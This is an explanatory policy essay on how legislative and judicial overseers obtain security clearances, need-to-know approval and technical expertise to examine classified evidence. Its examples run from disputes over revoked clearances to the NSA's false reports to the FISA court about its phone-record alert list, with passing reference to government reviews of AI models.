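The quickest remedy is to let a specialist see the evidence before her background investigation is over. The 1995 order permits temporary access in exceptional circumstances, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the head of an intelligence agency or a designee has a similar power for compartmented intelligence. An agency could in principle grant such access within a 30-day review. If the investigation later turns up a reason to refuse clearance, the agency can end the specialist's access, but she will already have read the file.

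The investigation may also not happen. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret clearances with compartmented access, for up to six months, so that new officials could start work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an essay by a former intelligence official, cites a report that one White House aide worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process and declined several times to begin it. She has since received a clearance, and it is unclear whether she had interim access. Still, the case suggests that a time limit does little unless someone is willing to enforce it against well-connected people.

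A preliminary determination, which people sometimes confuse with interim access, lets a new employee start work on the basis of clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, but it doesn't let them read classified evidence. According to incomplete agency data, about 80 per cent of workers start this way. In high-risk cases, the decision took an average of 24 days in the spring of 2026, which would leave our specialist six days of the review. Quick checks work best for people with simple histories, so a researcher with family abroad may gain least from either a preliminary determination or interim access.

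A better choice for a short review is someone who already has a clearance. Within the Defense Department, approving a vetted worker's move to a new organisation at the same or a lower level took about two days on average in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Agencies must generally accept each other's clearances, but it is hard to find out how often they do. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors with an unresolved alert from the automated checks can be unable to move to a new contract or special access programme, with no date for a decision.

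The larger drawback of relying on existing clearances is that it limits the overseer to people who have worked for the government or its contractors. Someone who spent ten years at the agency under review will understand its systems, but may also have designed them or hope to work there again. An overseer who wants an outsider's opinion has to have the outsider vetted.

She could do this in advance, with a standing pool of specialists whom an agency has already cleared. In the worked example, a pool would eliminate the 176-day delay. It would also give investigators time to check specialists' relatives and money abroad properly, so it is the only quick option that doesn't favour people whose backgrounds are easy to check.

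The sponsorship rules make a pool of cleared specialists awkward to set up. The government won't pay for an investigation until it has offered someone a position that requires one, and agencies may seek eligibility only where they can foresee a real need for access. A list of experts who might be useful one day would not qualify. But an agency that expects to review AI models every few months can fairly say it foresees the need, and it could hire the specialists part-time. It would then have to keep paying and vetting them, guess which skills it would need, and start replacing members at least seven months before they left. Whoever chose the members would have considerable influence over later reviews, so the agency whose work they will examine ought not to choose them.

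None of this helps non-citizens, except where section 2.6 applies. They can instead read a sanitised version of the evidence, which needs no clearance because the classified or dangerous parts have been removed. For a test of a model's hacking ability, this version might replace the secret targets and working attack code with short descriptions but keep the settings, the scores and the order of the model's actions.

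An uncleared specialist may be able to tell from a good sanitised log that the testers gave the model too little time or scored its answers inconsistently. She can't check whether an attack they marked as a failure would have worked after a one-line correction, because the line that needed correcting has been removed. Someone with access also has to decide what to remove. If that person works for the agency or company under review, the specialist can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or only embarrassing, unless a cleared colleague who is independent of both compares the original and sanitised logs for her.

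## Who decides that an aide or expert needs to know

Even after a specialist is cleared, someone must agree that she needs the evidence. Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides. According to a 2020 account by POGO, the congressional office decides under congressional rules, while the executive branch holds that the originating agency does.

In practice, whoever holds the documents usually decides who needs to see them. If a report on the missile interceptor is already in a committee's safe, the chair can show it to a cleared aide, subject to any conditions the agency attached. If the report is still at the Pentagon, the chair can only ask for the aide to see it. Most secret evidence starts out with an agency, so the agency's rule applies more often. The Senate also accepts that agencies should have some say. A committee's chair and ranking member decide which of their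 staff may enter special access programmes, but they do so "in coordination with the Intelligence Community".

### The argument from *Egan*

The executive branch bases its legal case on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a Navy submarine facility when the Navy denied him a clearance because of past criminal convictions. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The board held at first that it could review the Navy's reasons, but the Supreme Court held that no statute gave the board that power.

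Applied to an overseer's aide or expert, the argument runs as follows:

1. The president, as commander in chief, has authority to control access to national security information.
2. That authority comes from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.
3. Deciding whom to trust with a secret means predicting how a person will behave, and outsiders are badly placed to second-guess the prediction.
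4. Deciding who needs to know a secret is part of the same authority.
5. So the executive branch decides whether the aide needs to know, and neither a court nor a committee can overrule it.

*Egan* supports the first three premises fairly directly. The justices called granting a clearance a "sensitive and inherently discretionary judgment call". The Stanford Law Review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* quotes that passage, then warns that people often misunderstand the case. The fourth premise is not in *Egan*, because the Court was considering whether the Navy could trust a labourer, and Congress was not a party.

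The Court's reason for deferring to the Navy also doesn't easily apply to need-to-know. The Navy may well be better than a personnel board at predicting whether someone will betray a secret, but a Senate committee knows at least as well as the Navy what the committee's work requires. The agency knows what is in the document and may be right that it wouldn't help the committee, but it could explain this to the chair and let him decide.

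The second premise is not enough for the executive branch's case, because Congress may still be able to limit a power it did not grant. The justices in *Egan* said courts should hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and the Constitution lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules for them. In a brief on clearance revocations, ACLU of the District of Columbia (2026) argues that Congress's use of its own powers in this area shows that the president's are not plenary. The Atomic Energy Act, which sets separate rules for nuclear-weapons secrets, is a good example of Congress using those powers.

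Lower courts have nonetheless read *Egan* broadly. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, that *Egan* bars even constitutional claims. The FBI had revoked Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and he attributed the revocation to his race, national origin and speech. In April 2026 another appeals court ruled that *Egan* limits what judges may review but doesn't take away their jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* says the broad reading misinterprets a decision about a narrow statutory dispute. That may be right as history, but an employee in Washington who loses a clearance still has to show that *Lee* doesn't apply. None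 of these cases concerned a committee that wanted its own expert to see a document.

### What the agencies are protecting

Agencies have good reasons to want control over who sees secret evidence. Suppose a secret report quotes a conversation between three foreign officials. A physicist might see only a discussion of missile fuel, while the agency knows that the quotation could reveal which room has a microphone in it. An allied service may have supplied the recording on condition that few people see it. If the conversation reaches a newspaper, investigators will want a complete list of who read the report, and they are more likely to get one if a single agency controls access than if a dozen committees can each add names.

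These are strong reasons for letting an agency keep the list, choose the reading room and object to a particular person, but weaker reasons for letting it refuse that person without explanation. In rare cases, such as when an informant's life depends on a handful of people keeping quiet, the agency may have to refuse everyone, however qualified.

The agency also has a conflict of interest when the evidence concerns its own work. If the officials who run the interceptor programme admit a physicist, she may find that the tests were worthless, or she may leak, and they will get the blame either way. If they turn her away, most of the harm falls on the committee. Officials could therefore refuse too often even if they don't want to hide anything. Committees are biased towards admitting people, because they gain from a discovery, while the agency loses the source if someone talks.

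### Four means of control

An agency can keep a person from evidence in four ways:

- It can refuse her eligibility, so that she never gets a clearance.
- It can accept her clearance but refuse her need-to-know for a particular item.
- It can leave her off the access list of a restricted programme.
- It can revoke the clearance she already has.

If the programme is restricted, she may never learn that it exists.

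The best-known refusal of eligibility is Egan's, but he worked on a naval base, not for an overseer. Refusals of congressional aides rarely become public. A president can let his own choices past this stage, but a senator who needs a physicist quickly cannot. Cohen, Bertrand and Holmes (2026), in *Trump's intel choice had no intel experience*, reported that Bill Pulte, a housing official, had no clearance and had not been vetted when President Trump picked him as acting director of national intelligence. The director's office asked for a background investigation only days after the announcement, and the reporters' sources expected Trump to give Pulte access without waiting for it.

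### Order 140.1 and the nuclear safety board

The Energy Department's dispute with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows how an agency can refuse need-to-know to an entire staff. Congress created the board in 1988 to check safety at nuclear weapons plants. The board can't order the department to do anything, so its influence depends on what its engineers find and can prove. The engineers hold clearances and understand the evidence, and most overseers lack such help.

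In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed what the board could ask for. The order put less hazardous facilities outside the board's normal oversight and let officials withhold documents that preceded a decision. It also defined public health and safety as covering only people beyond the site boundary, which excluded the plant's own workers. The department described the order, which replaced a 2001 manual, as a clarification of roles. The board replied that the law that created it contained no such limits.

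The effect was clearest at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. Officials kept the board's staff out of the deliberations in which reviewers weigh the risks of handling nuclear explosives. This is reasonable in one respect, because reviewers may speak less frankly in front of an inspector. But an engineer who reads only the final report can't tell which doubts the reviewers raised and dropped.

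Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act requires the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that the board considers necessary. This moved most of the need-to-know decision from the agency to the overseer, though the secretary of energy can still refuse access to anyone who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. The department revised its order in 2020, and the two bodies signed an agreement on working practices in February 2022, nearly four years after the original order.

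This is the best American precedent for an overseer that wants to decide for itself what its experts should see. It may be an easier case than most, however, because Congress was protecting a body it had already set up for one technical purpose, and the department's evidence did not come from spies.

### The auditors and the intelligence agencies

GAO, Congress's auditor, has had less success with the intelligence agencies. Its auditors can obtain high clearances, but the agencies object that the subject of the audit belongs to the intelligence committees.

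GAO relies on a general statute that gives it a right to agency records. The Justice Department concluded in 1988 that Congress had instead given the job of overseeing intelligence to its intelligence committees. GAO can't easily test this in court, because the same body of law bars it from suing for records on activities the president designates as foreign intelligence.

Members of Congress tried to settle the question by statute in 2010. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and the final law only required the director of national intelligence to consult the head of GAO and then write a directive on GAO's access. The resulting directive, Intelligence Community Directive 114, was issued in 2011 and tells agencies to cooperate with GAO as a rule. But agencies must generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' remit from GAO reviews of "core" intelligence activities,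 which include collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding.

The agency initially decides what counts as core intelligence work, and much depends on that decision. GAO can still do useful work outside that core, as its audits of clearance delays show. The agencies can fairly say that a single channel to Congress reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means that two committees with modest staffs must do without the auditors the rest of Congress uses to check whether a programme works.

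### The airport-screening report

Officials can also keep someone off an access list by doing nothing. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in March 2026 that the department had refused to take a routine administrative step that would have given his investigators access to a classified intelligence programme. Another intelligence agency had already approved the request. The investigators wanted access for a review related to the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. On this account, nobody had found the investigators untrustworthy or their work irrelevant, so they had no finding to contest.

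Cuffari's letter listed six other systems that the department had closed to his office, including the database of employees and contractors eligible for classified access. He also complained that officials now made him justify requests under a "manufactured and confusing framework" of six variables. The Inspector General Act allows a department to block its inspector general on national security grounds, but the department must formally invoke that power and notify Congress. Cuffari said it had not done so.

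The dispute became public because of a report on airport checkpoints. In July 2025 the department stopped making passengers take off their shoes. Cuffari's office then sent undercover auditors through security with simulated prohibited items, and it completed a classified report by the end of the year. Sources told CBS News that the report raised serious concerns about the new policy. The department had 90 days to respond with a plan of correction but appears to have missed the deadline.

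Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, confronted Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, about the report at a hearing in March. He said he had heard that her department had forbidden Cuffari to discuss it with certain committees, and that GAO could not get the report or interview screening staff. The department's top lawyer had warned Cuffari that telling Congress about his access problems could amount to "bad faith". Department lawyers briefed members instead. A former official who had overseen such tests called this "completely inappropriate".

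The report needed protection, since a list of what gets past the scanners would help a hijacker. Similar results leaked in 2015, when screeners had missed mock weapons in most attempts at 15 airports, and the secretary at the time responded by retraining the screeners. But fear of a leak doesn't explain why the department's lawyers could brief members and the auditors could not. A member who wanted to know how many tests the failures came from, or whether the auditors had picked the weakest checkpoints, would have had to ask lawyers who had not done the tests and whose own department had failed them. In its statement to CBS News, the department said it was confident in its security and had run more than 1,000 covert tests of its own in a year.

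### Revoked clearances

Aides who already help interpret secret evidence can lose their clearances. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. They included Maher Bitar, the national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff, who had played a leading part in Trump's first impeachment. One American official told The Spokesman-Review that revoking a Senate aide's clearance came close to crossing a constitutional line and may have crossed it. The Washington Times (2025) also named Thomas West, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Senators can still employ aides who lose their clearances, but can no longer ask them to interpret classified documents.

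Gabbard said that a clearance is "a privilege, not a right" and that the 37 had betrayed the public's trust. In her memorandum, she accused them of "some or all" of a list of offences, which included politicising intelligence and failing to protect secrets. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) complained in a letter to her that their committee received the memorandum only after it had become public. Hannah (2026), in *Purged by Tweet*, describes learning from a friend's email, after 41 years in intelligence, that he was one of the 37. A year later he still didn't know what he was supposed to have done. This is only his side of the story, but nobody could tell from a collective accusation of "some or all" offences which ones they were personally accused of.

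Some of the charges could be true of some of the people. If an official leaked or faked an assessment, an agency should be able to cut off his access quickly, even if he now works for a senator. A finding about that individual would let the senator judge whether he had done either. Without one, the senator can't tell a security measure from an attempt to weaken his office.

The revocations also leave fewer former officials with clearances whom an overseer could quickly bring in as outside specialists. Trump had already revoked the clearances of 51 former intelligence officials on his first day back in office because of a letter they signed in 2020, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). The 37 people whose clearances Gabbard revoked included Vinh Nguyen, whom TRT World's *Gabbard revokes 37 security clearances over Obama-era Russia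 intel report* describes as the first chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Few people have both that experience and the right clearances, and a committee with questions about a classified AI system would now have one fewer person to consult.

### Mark Zaid's lawsuit

Mark Zaid is a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers and intelligence officers for more than three decades. His clients have included the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. He needs a clearance to read the evidence in his clients' cases. In March 2025 Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and other named people, and Zaid sued in May.

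Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid on 23 December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) opens with the principle that officials may not use their power to retaliate against people for their speech. Ali accepted that courts can't second-guess a prediction about whether someone is a security risk, but he found that nobody had made one about Zaid, who was objecting to the lack of any individual review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on his claims of retaliation, denial of due process, and interference with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

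Foretek (2026), in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, reported that the government told the court it would obey the injunction while it appealed. Zaid got his clearance back, but the protection is limited because Ali left agencies free to revoke the clearance again for independent reasons.

A panel of the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 14 May 2026, together with the government's appeals over similar orders against law firms. The government argued that courts could not review a revocation even if the president based it on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. The government's lawyer said courts could not review that either and the only remedies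 were impeachment, elections and changes in the law, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

His answer strengthens Congress's position, perhaps more than he intended. If Congress can remedy a bad revocation by changing the law, then the president does not have exclusive control over clearances, and Congress could presumably also legislate on which of its own experts need to know.

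The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) listed the case as awaiting decision in June, and no ruling has been reported since. *Lee* is the main obstacle for Zaid. His lawyer's best answer is that the FBI tested Lee three times before it acted, whereas Trump announced a result and told agencies to carry it out. If the judges accept this distinction, agencies will have to review people individually before revoking their clearances. That would slow a purge and put reasons on the record. It would not give anyone access to a document, because Zaid's injunction restores his eligibility without changing whether he has a need to know.

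### White House approval to testify

The easiest expert to consult on an agency's evidence is often the employee who produced it. For example, a committee without a cleared physicist can ask the agency's test engineer to explain sensor readings in a closed hearing. Since November 2026, the engineer has needed White House approval before agreeing to appear.

Will Scharf, the White House counsel, told agencies' lawyers in a memo on Monday 16 November that agencies must get approval from his office and the Office of Legislative Affairs "before any agency personnel may agree to appear before any congressional committee". Democrats were due to take control of both chambers two months later. SEJ's *White House To Require Federal Employees Get OK Before Testifying On Hill* (2026) quotes Politico, which reviewed the memo. PBS News also obtained it.

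Some headlines went further than the memo, including IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas*, which its own article doesn't support. The memo contains no instructions for an employee under subpoena and no timetable for approval. It covers current executive branch staff, so it may not apply to former officials, but they can face other kinds of pressure. In April 2025 the Justice Department sent armed marshals towards the home of Liz Oyer, its dismissed pardon attorney, with a letter warning her that executive privilege restricted her testimony, according to ABC News' *Justice Department seeks to restrict testimony of fired pardon attorney*.

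Scharf called the rule part of an "established White House consultation process". The law firm Sheppard, in *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already* (2026), calls the rule unprecedented in modern times and expects it to greatly slow oversight, since hundreds of officials testify each year. Sheppard advises companies on congressional investigations and was telling them to prepare for more. An older precedent dates from 1909, when President Taft barred federal employees from answering Congress except through the heads of their departments, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Can the White House block agency officials from testifying to Congress?* Congress responded with a statute, still in force, that bars anyone from interfering with employees' right to give it information.

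Whether the memo breaks that statute may depend on how the White House uses it. Waiting a day for approval would be a nuisance, but if approval never comes, the engineer will have to choose between obeying her employer and helping the committee. Scharf has promised more guidance on "other engagements with Congress", which might include the informal briefings where aides learn most of what they know.

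### What Congress can do about a refusal

Congress has the most control when it specifies in law who decides that an aide or expert needs to know, as it did for the nuclear safety board. But the president can veto such a law, and it is his agencies that refuse access. After a veto threat in 2010, the intelligence director wrote the directive on GAO's access. The safety board's amendment went into the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely want to lose. That bill is probably the best route for similar rules.

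Congress can also put conditions on money. Its spending acts have long forbidden agencies to pay the salary of an official who prevents another employee from communicating with Congress. GAO can find that an agency has broken this rule, but it can't withhold the salary. Cutting the programme's funding would get more attention, but a committee that thinks the interceptor matters may not want to do that to get a physicist access.

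A subpoena can bring a document into the committee's possession, where the committee's own need-to-know rule has more force, but it can't give the physicist a clearance. If an official defies the subpoena, the chamber can refer him for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Either chamber can in theory have its sergeant-at-arms arrest him, but neither has done so since the 1930s. Enforcing a subpoena in court can take years. Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, defied a House subpoena in 2019 on Trump's instructions and testified only in 2021, after Trump had left office.

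Most disputes therefore end in negotiation, and courts have encouraged this. In 1977, when a House subcommittee and the Justice Department fought over records of national security wiretaps, the D.C. Circuit refused to accept that either had absolute authority and pressed them to compromise. The two sides negotiated over details such as how many files the subcommittee's staff could inspect and whether their notes could leave the building.

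An agency can usually wait longer than a committee, because it already has the evidence and the committee's members face an election every two years. A chair is more likely to succeed if he has something the agency wants, such as a vote on its budget, and if he asks for something specific. "Let our physicist read the annex in your building, without taking notes" is harder to refuse than a demand for everything. Even so, bargaining can take weeks, and a government review of an AI model may last only 30 days.

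## What an overseer cannot judge without technical help

A committee that negotiates access to the annex may still be unable to interpret it, that is, to work out what it shows and whether the agency's account of it is right. Overseers and agencies mostly fight about access, because that is what an agency can refuse. But an overseer who can see the evidence and has no one to interpret it is in one way worse off than if the agency had refused her, because the agency can now truthfully say that it showed her everything.

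### Understanding, noticing and testing

Interpreting a document involves understanding it, noticing what is missing from it, and testing its claims without relying on the people who made them.

Suppose an agency reports that its missile interceptor hit the target in eight of ten tests. A general aide can look up what the agency counts as a hit, compare the result with last year's, and ask whether there were other tests. If a briefer takes a few hours to explain the report, she can probably understand most of it, but not the sensor readings behind it.

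An overseer can notice an omission in a missile defense report if she has something to compare it with, such as an earlier edition that had a chapter on failures. If no edition ever mentioned decoys, nothing will look wrong to her. A physicist would expect a section on decoys and ask why it was missing, because an interceptor that can't tell a warhead from a balloon isn't much use.

To test the claim of eight hits, someone has to recalculate them from the raw readings. That takes a physicist, the data, suitable software and probably some weeks. The aide can still make simpler checks, such as counting the entries in the test log or asking an engineer at another site the same question.

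| Task | What a general aide can do | What needs a specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Learn the terms, follow the argument, summarise it | Read raw data, computer code or design documents |
| Noticing what is missing | Compare the document with earlier reports, budgets and laws | Know which tests and records ought to exist |
| Testing a claim | Count, cross-check papers, question a second witness | Redo the analysis or try out the system |

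### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a classified briefing on a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that monitored the international communications of people in the United States without warrants. His staff said he had not been briefed on it before, UPI (2005) reported. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, by hand so that his staff would not see anything classified.

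Rockefeller told Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme (Shrader, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*). He also said that he couldn't resolve his concerns without more information and "independent legal or technical expertise" (Kalven, 2006, *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*).

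He needed independent expertise because the administration's own experts could answer his questions but were defending the programme. His own staff could not provide it because, as ACLU's *Good NSA Scandal Resource* points out, even staff with the highest clearances were not allowed into the briefings.

Rockefeller knew enough to be worried but couldn't test what he had heard. Tom Daschle, then leader of the Senate Democrats, had trouble noticing what was missing from his briefings in 2002 and 2004, where he could not take notes or bring staff. After newspapers described the programme in December 2005, he said the briefings had contained "omissions of consequence". "You don't even know what questions to ask," he said in an interview that Kalven quotes.

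When Rockefeller released the letter, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, responded that senators have "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). He said Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with other members who had been briefed, and recalled him expressing support for the programme as recently as two weeks earlier. The letter proves that Rockefeller had doubts in 2003, but not that he kept pressing them.

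However, Roberts's advice would have done little to solve Rockefeller's problem. The two senators had attended many of the same briefings, so they could have compared memories, but neither could have supplied a fact that the briefers left out. A senator can also try to cut a programme's funding, but he would struggle to persuade colleagues to join him if he couldn't say what was wrong with the programme.

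He may have been freer to consult people than he thought. Jane Harman, his counterpart in the House, complained in 2006 that members who received such restricted notices could not consult their counsel. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* suggests that the ban was more a convention than a binding rule, though few senators would want to test that by telling an engineer about a secret wiretapping programme.

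### What the surveillance court was told

Unlike Rockefeller, the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received written reports, could question witnesses under oath and could order the government to reply. Even so, for more than two years they misunderstood how the NSA was using Americans' telephone records.

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk. These records were metadata, which showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people who were not under investigation. The court therefore let analysts search the archive for a number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to a terrorist target.

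The NSA also had an alert list of phone numbers, and every day its computers compared incoming call records with the list and notified analysts of any match. In August 2006 the agency told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the standard of suspicion, and that every domestic number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met that standard. The NSA repeated much the same description in every later report, up to December 2008.

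It was wrong, as Judge Reggie Walton noted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* of 2 March 2009. On 15 January, only 1,935 of the list's 17,835 numbers, or about 11 per cent, had met the standard. The list was divided into approved and unapproved numbers. A match with an approved number could set off an automatic search of the archive for that number's contacts. A match with an unapproved number alerted an analyst and could set off automatic searches only in other NSA archives, where the court's condition didn't apply.

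NSA staff had apparently believed that the court's condition covered searches of "archived" data but not the comparison of new records as they arrived. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Because the NSA decided when to archive the records, the reading would have let it choose when the court's condition applied.

The agency's reports described the list in fairly plain English, and the judges understood them without difficulty. The judges had no reason to think anything was missing. They would have found the error only by testing the description against the system.

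A simple count of the entries on the list would have shown that something was wrong. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, admitted in a sworn declaration that the reports had even given the wrong size for the list, because the figures came from a separate table of approved numbers. The December 2008 report gave 27,090 numbers as of early November, while the real list had fewer than 18,000 ten weeks later. But anyone counting would first have had to know that there were two tables, and the reports to the court mentioned only one.

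Judge Malcolm Howard received the NSA's 18-page report the day before the first renewal hearing, in August 2006. At the hearing, he told the agency's witness that he had reviewed it and asked the witness to affirm that it was accurate. He could do little else in a day without someone who could examine the system for him.

### "No single person"

The false description began as a lawyer's draft. In August 2006 a managing attorney at the NSA emailed it to colleagues, asking them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The main reviewer on the operational side thought the lawyers' account was legally correct, even though it left out one of the list's two parts. Alexander concluded that the reviewers had never fully understood what the others meant by their terms.

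Alexander then wrote in his declaration that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture, the statement for which the episode is best known. The government filed the declaration on 17 February 2009 with the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). Walton quoted the statement twice in his order two weeks later, the second time without the word "technical". Some accounts of the case mistakenly treat the statement as the court's own finding.

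Walton read the sentence as describing the situation in August 2006 and thought little had changed since. On 18 February 2009, the day after he received the declaration, NSA staff discovered that a second tool had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. Walton wrote that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was following the rules.

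*Keith Alexander's Ignorance By Design*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, doubts Alexander's explanation because he gave it in a passage about legal compliance, not system architecture. The doubt seems justified, since Alexander's own declaration listed at least ten people who knew, or may have known, that the alert list contained unapproved numbers. Any of them could have corrected the description without understanding the whole system.

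Most of the people on Alexander's list may never have read the reports to the court. The five who were supposed to receive them were programme managers and lawyers, and the two computer scientists and the technical director were not among the intended recipients. The agency had people who understood the alert list, but it was nobody's job to compare the alert list with what the court was being told.

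Alexander found no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the court, though he was judging his own staff. Walton suspected that the NSA had simply treated these records like its other collections, to which the court's conditions didn't apply. If he was right, some of the trouble came from the agency's attitude to the court's orders, which an engineer could have exposed but not changed.

### How the mistake came to light

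Justice Department lawyers found the error after asking at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009 how the alert process worked. The answer didn't match the reports, so they emailed the agency that day to check. The NSA confirmed most of their understanding on 14 January, and the department told the court the next day.

This is evidence that people who aren't specialists can test technical claims. The officials worked in a legal division, and they succeeded because they knew what the court had been told and could question someone who knew the system. But department officials had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions without finding the problem, and the first false report was nearly 29 months old by the time they found it. An engineer told to trace one unapproved number through the system might well have found the problem in 2006.

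The NSA's inspector general came close to catching the false description. In April 2006 his office suggested that the court's order spell out the alert process, but the agency's intelligence staff did not adopt the suggestion. When his office studied the programme later that year, those staff indicated that the numbers on the list had been approved, so the office concentrated on other searches. The judges might have been somewhat reassured that an inspector general, a general counsel and a compliance office were all reviewing the programme. But all three were mostly checking how analysts searched the stored records, and none of them noticed that the description was false.

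Once Walton knew something was wrong, he needed little technical help to pursue it. A general aide could have drafted most of the questions that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) put to the government on 28 January, including who had known about the unapproved numbers and why the NSA's own overseers had missed them.

He was also right not to accept the NSA's software repairs as proof that the problem was solved. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard, without realising which records they were searching. The agency retrained them and changed its software so that an analyst had to switch on access deliberately. The following winter, two analysts used another 280 unchecked numbers.

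Walton barred the agency from searching the records for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, except to meet an imminent threat to life. He also required an affidavit that any technical repair had been tested and shown to work, but he still had to rely on the government to run the tests and swear to the results. (Congress has since given the court a way to call on technical advisers.)

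The NSA's own review shows roughly what a proper test would have involved. The agency's declassified *Business Records FISA Review* (2013) describes how a team of technical, legal and operational experts drew a diagram of the entire flow of data and examined each component against the court's requirements. Few overseers could do this without the agency's help. The review did not end the violations quickly, and the NSA reported more of them at the end of April 2009, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

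### Technical capacity in Congress

Technical capacity means the skills, tools and time that an overseer can draw on to test what evidence shows. Congress once had its own agency that could supply some of this, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding.

The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has posted two of the office's studies of electronic surveillance, from 1985 and 1995. The office had been closed for eight years when Rockefeller wrote to Cheney. It could not have examined the NSA's programme for him anyway, because he wasn't allowed to tell anyone about it. But a surveillance expert could have taught him or his staff beforehand what to ask about any such programme, which might have helped Daschle too.

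GAO has since taken on part of the work through a science and technology team it set up in January 2019. The team began with about 50 people and more than doubled within a few years. It can assess a new technology or help auditors examine a weapons programme. It is less useful for evidence like Rockefeller's, because GAO has so little access to core intelligence work. Congress's technical staff have therefore grown mostly in areas where access was already easier.

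Headcounts are a poor guide to whether a committee could test a secret claim. The Senate's 2019 count of cleared staff, for instance, doesn't show how many could read a diagram of a computer system, and a count of science degrees would include people without clearances. A committee with 40 cleared aides and five technically trained aides might have nobody who was both.

Even a count of people with both a security clearance and technical expertise would not show whether their knowledge was current or in the right field. A cleared chemist, for example, would be little help with telephone databases. The count also would not show whether an aide had the data, the software and a free month to do the work, or whether the chair would listen to her. The NSA employed many computer scientists, yet for more than two years it gave a court a false description of its own system.

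Oversight bodies also tend to look for the problems they know how to find. Niskanen Center's *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* argues that those supervising government computer projects are good at catching fraud and broken rules but "functionally blind" to the risk that a system won't work. The think tank wants supervisors to demand live demonstrations within months of funding a project. A demonstration lets a generalist do some testing without reading code. For example, a judge could have asked the NSA to put an unapproved number through the alert process while he watched. The agency would have chosen the room and the equipment, but the demonstration would have been hard to rig if an expert had chosen the number.

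### Good judgement and honest briefers

One could argue that overseers don't need technical capacity of their own. Judges and legislators have always relied on experts to explain things, and nobody expects a senator to check a bridge's engineering before voting to pay for it. On this view, an overseer needs the judgement to weigh what she hears and people who will tell her the truth.

Overseers can answer many of their questions without technical help. To show that the telephone programme was worth having, the government cited 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that followed. Walton replied that merely opening an investigation didn't seem particularly significant, and told the government to justify the programme, which had been running for nearly three years. He could weigh its benefit against the intrusion on privacy without an engineer.

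Technical help would not prevent every misstatement either. Margulies's *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* discusses a later failure before the same court, the FBI's flawed request to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI had left out or misstated facts about people and sources, and a computer scientist would have been no better placed than a judge to catch those errors.

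The objection also holds where the overseer can consult a competent expert who has nothing to gain from the answer, such as a physicist from another laboratory who could explain the interceptor tests. But if the evidence is secret, the physicist needs access too, so the objection becomes an argument for admitting outside specialists.

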